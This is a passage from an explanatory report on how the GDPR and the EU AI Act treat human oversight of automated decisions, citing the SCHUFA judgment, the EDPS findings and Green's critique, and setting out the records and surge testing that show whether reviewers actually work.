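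In its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union extended the rules. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score for a person whose loan application was then refused. The agency argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It reasoned that splitting the process between two organisations would otherwise leave a gap in people's protection.

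SCHUFA therefore makes it risky to rely on a final reviewer who nearly always follows a score. The Court didn't say what rate of agreement would be too high. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a report on human oversight, cites an audit that found Spanish police followed a domestic violence risk tool in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that such a rate may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about independent judgement.

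The right to contest a decision also takes up reviewers' time. Suppose the system decides 570 loan applications an hour itself. If 1% of those applicants ask for a person to review the decision, the team gets about six extra cases an hour, which raises utilisation from 83% to 99%. If an organisation plans only for abstentions, these requests may use up its spare capacity before any surge begins.

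### Can oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He argues that requiring it anyway gives agencies a false sense of security about faulty systems and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would instead make an agency show in advance that an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight, and then submit the plan to public review.

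Several cases in the EDPS report fit this criticism. In Poland, advisers at public employment offices could override a system that sorted jobseekers into categories, but heavy workloads and poor training made this difficult, and some managers discouraged or banned it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff processed automated debt notices without proper review because management put volume ahead of accuracy. In both cases a person was formally responsible, but working conditions made their review ineffective.

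Even reviewers with plenty of time may approve discriminatory decisions if they think their employer wants them to. The EDPS also describes an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias and others from one that wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

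The AI Act requires providers to reduce risks through design first, and human oversight is particularly for the risks that remain. The EDPS likewise says that oversight can't compensate for a fundamentally flawed system. This answers the charge that the law excuses bad systems, but it doesn't show that oversight of the remaining risks works. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) finds that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight.

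Johann Laux, whose work the EDPS summarises, proposes instead to design institutions on the assumption that overseers may be biased or make mistakes. Organisations would have to justify using a system, rotate overseers, involve several people in decisions, and publish tests of how well the oversight performs. People could also challenge the results in court. Much of this resembles what Green wants, with individual reviewers kept as one part of a larger structure.

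Abstention systems are easier to defend against Green's criticism than a general promise that "a human is in the loop", because an organisation can measure how many wrong provisional decisions the reviewers correct. If they correct nine of the ten wrong decisions in a normal hour, the review is useful. But relying on a figure from normal hours during a surge would create the false security that Green describes.

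### Records that show the backup works

The law requires some records, but most of those that would reveal an overloaded review team are only prudent:

| Record | Status |
|---|---|
| The system's automatic logs | Required; deployers must keep those they control for at least six months |
| Risk analysis, test results and stated accuracy | Required of providers |
| Description of oversight in a fundamental rights impact assessment | Required of public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance |
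| Reports of serious incidents | Required when they happen |
| Reviewers' training, authority and working hours | Prudent; the Act requires trained people with authority but specifies no such record |
| Arrivals, waiting times and utilisation for each hour | Prudent |
| Time per case, reversals and results on seeded test cases | Prudent |
| Cases that expired without review, and every change of threshold | Prudent |

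The impact assessment is the closest thing in the Act to a compulsory capacity plan. The deployer must describe how it will carry out oversight and what it will do if the risks materialise, and must update the assessment when circumstances change. It could also state its reviewers' normal workload, the most they can handle during a surge and who may pause the system, although the Act doesn't require any of these.

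The GDPR makes some of the prudent records practically necessary, because an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies. If it claims that reviewers make the decisions, it needs evidence that they examined the cases. A log that records only that the system deferred a case at 2:05 p.m. and someone closed it at 2:50 p.m. doesn't show how long that person spent on it.

Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. The patient who challenged Cigna's denial won seven months after the blood test, and comparing one winter with the next takes more than a year of data. Data protection law limits how long an organisation can keep personal data, but the organisation can keep anonymous hourly totals for longer. Records of individual reviewers' speed and accuracy are also personal data, so managers need a clear purpose for collecting them.

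A surge exercise would give the most direct evidence. The example team could add 18 old cases with known answers to the normal 30 an hour for two hours. At their usual pace, the six reviewers would finish 72 of the 96 cases, including about 27 old ones, just enough to detect a fall in accuracy from a well-established 90% to 70%. The queue would reach 24, so the exercise would also test whether anyone starts the surge plan. Afterwards, the manager could remove the remaining old cases, leaving about 15 real ones that would take two and a half hours to clear.
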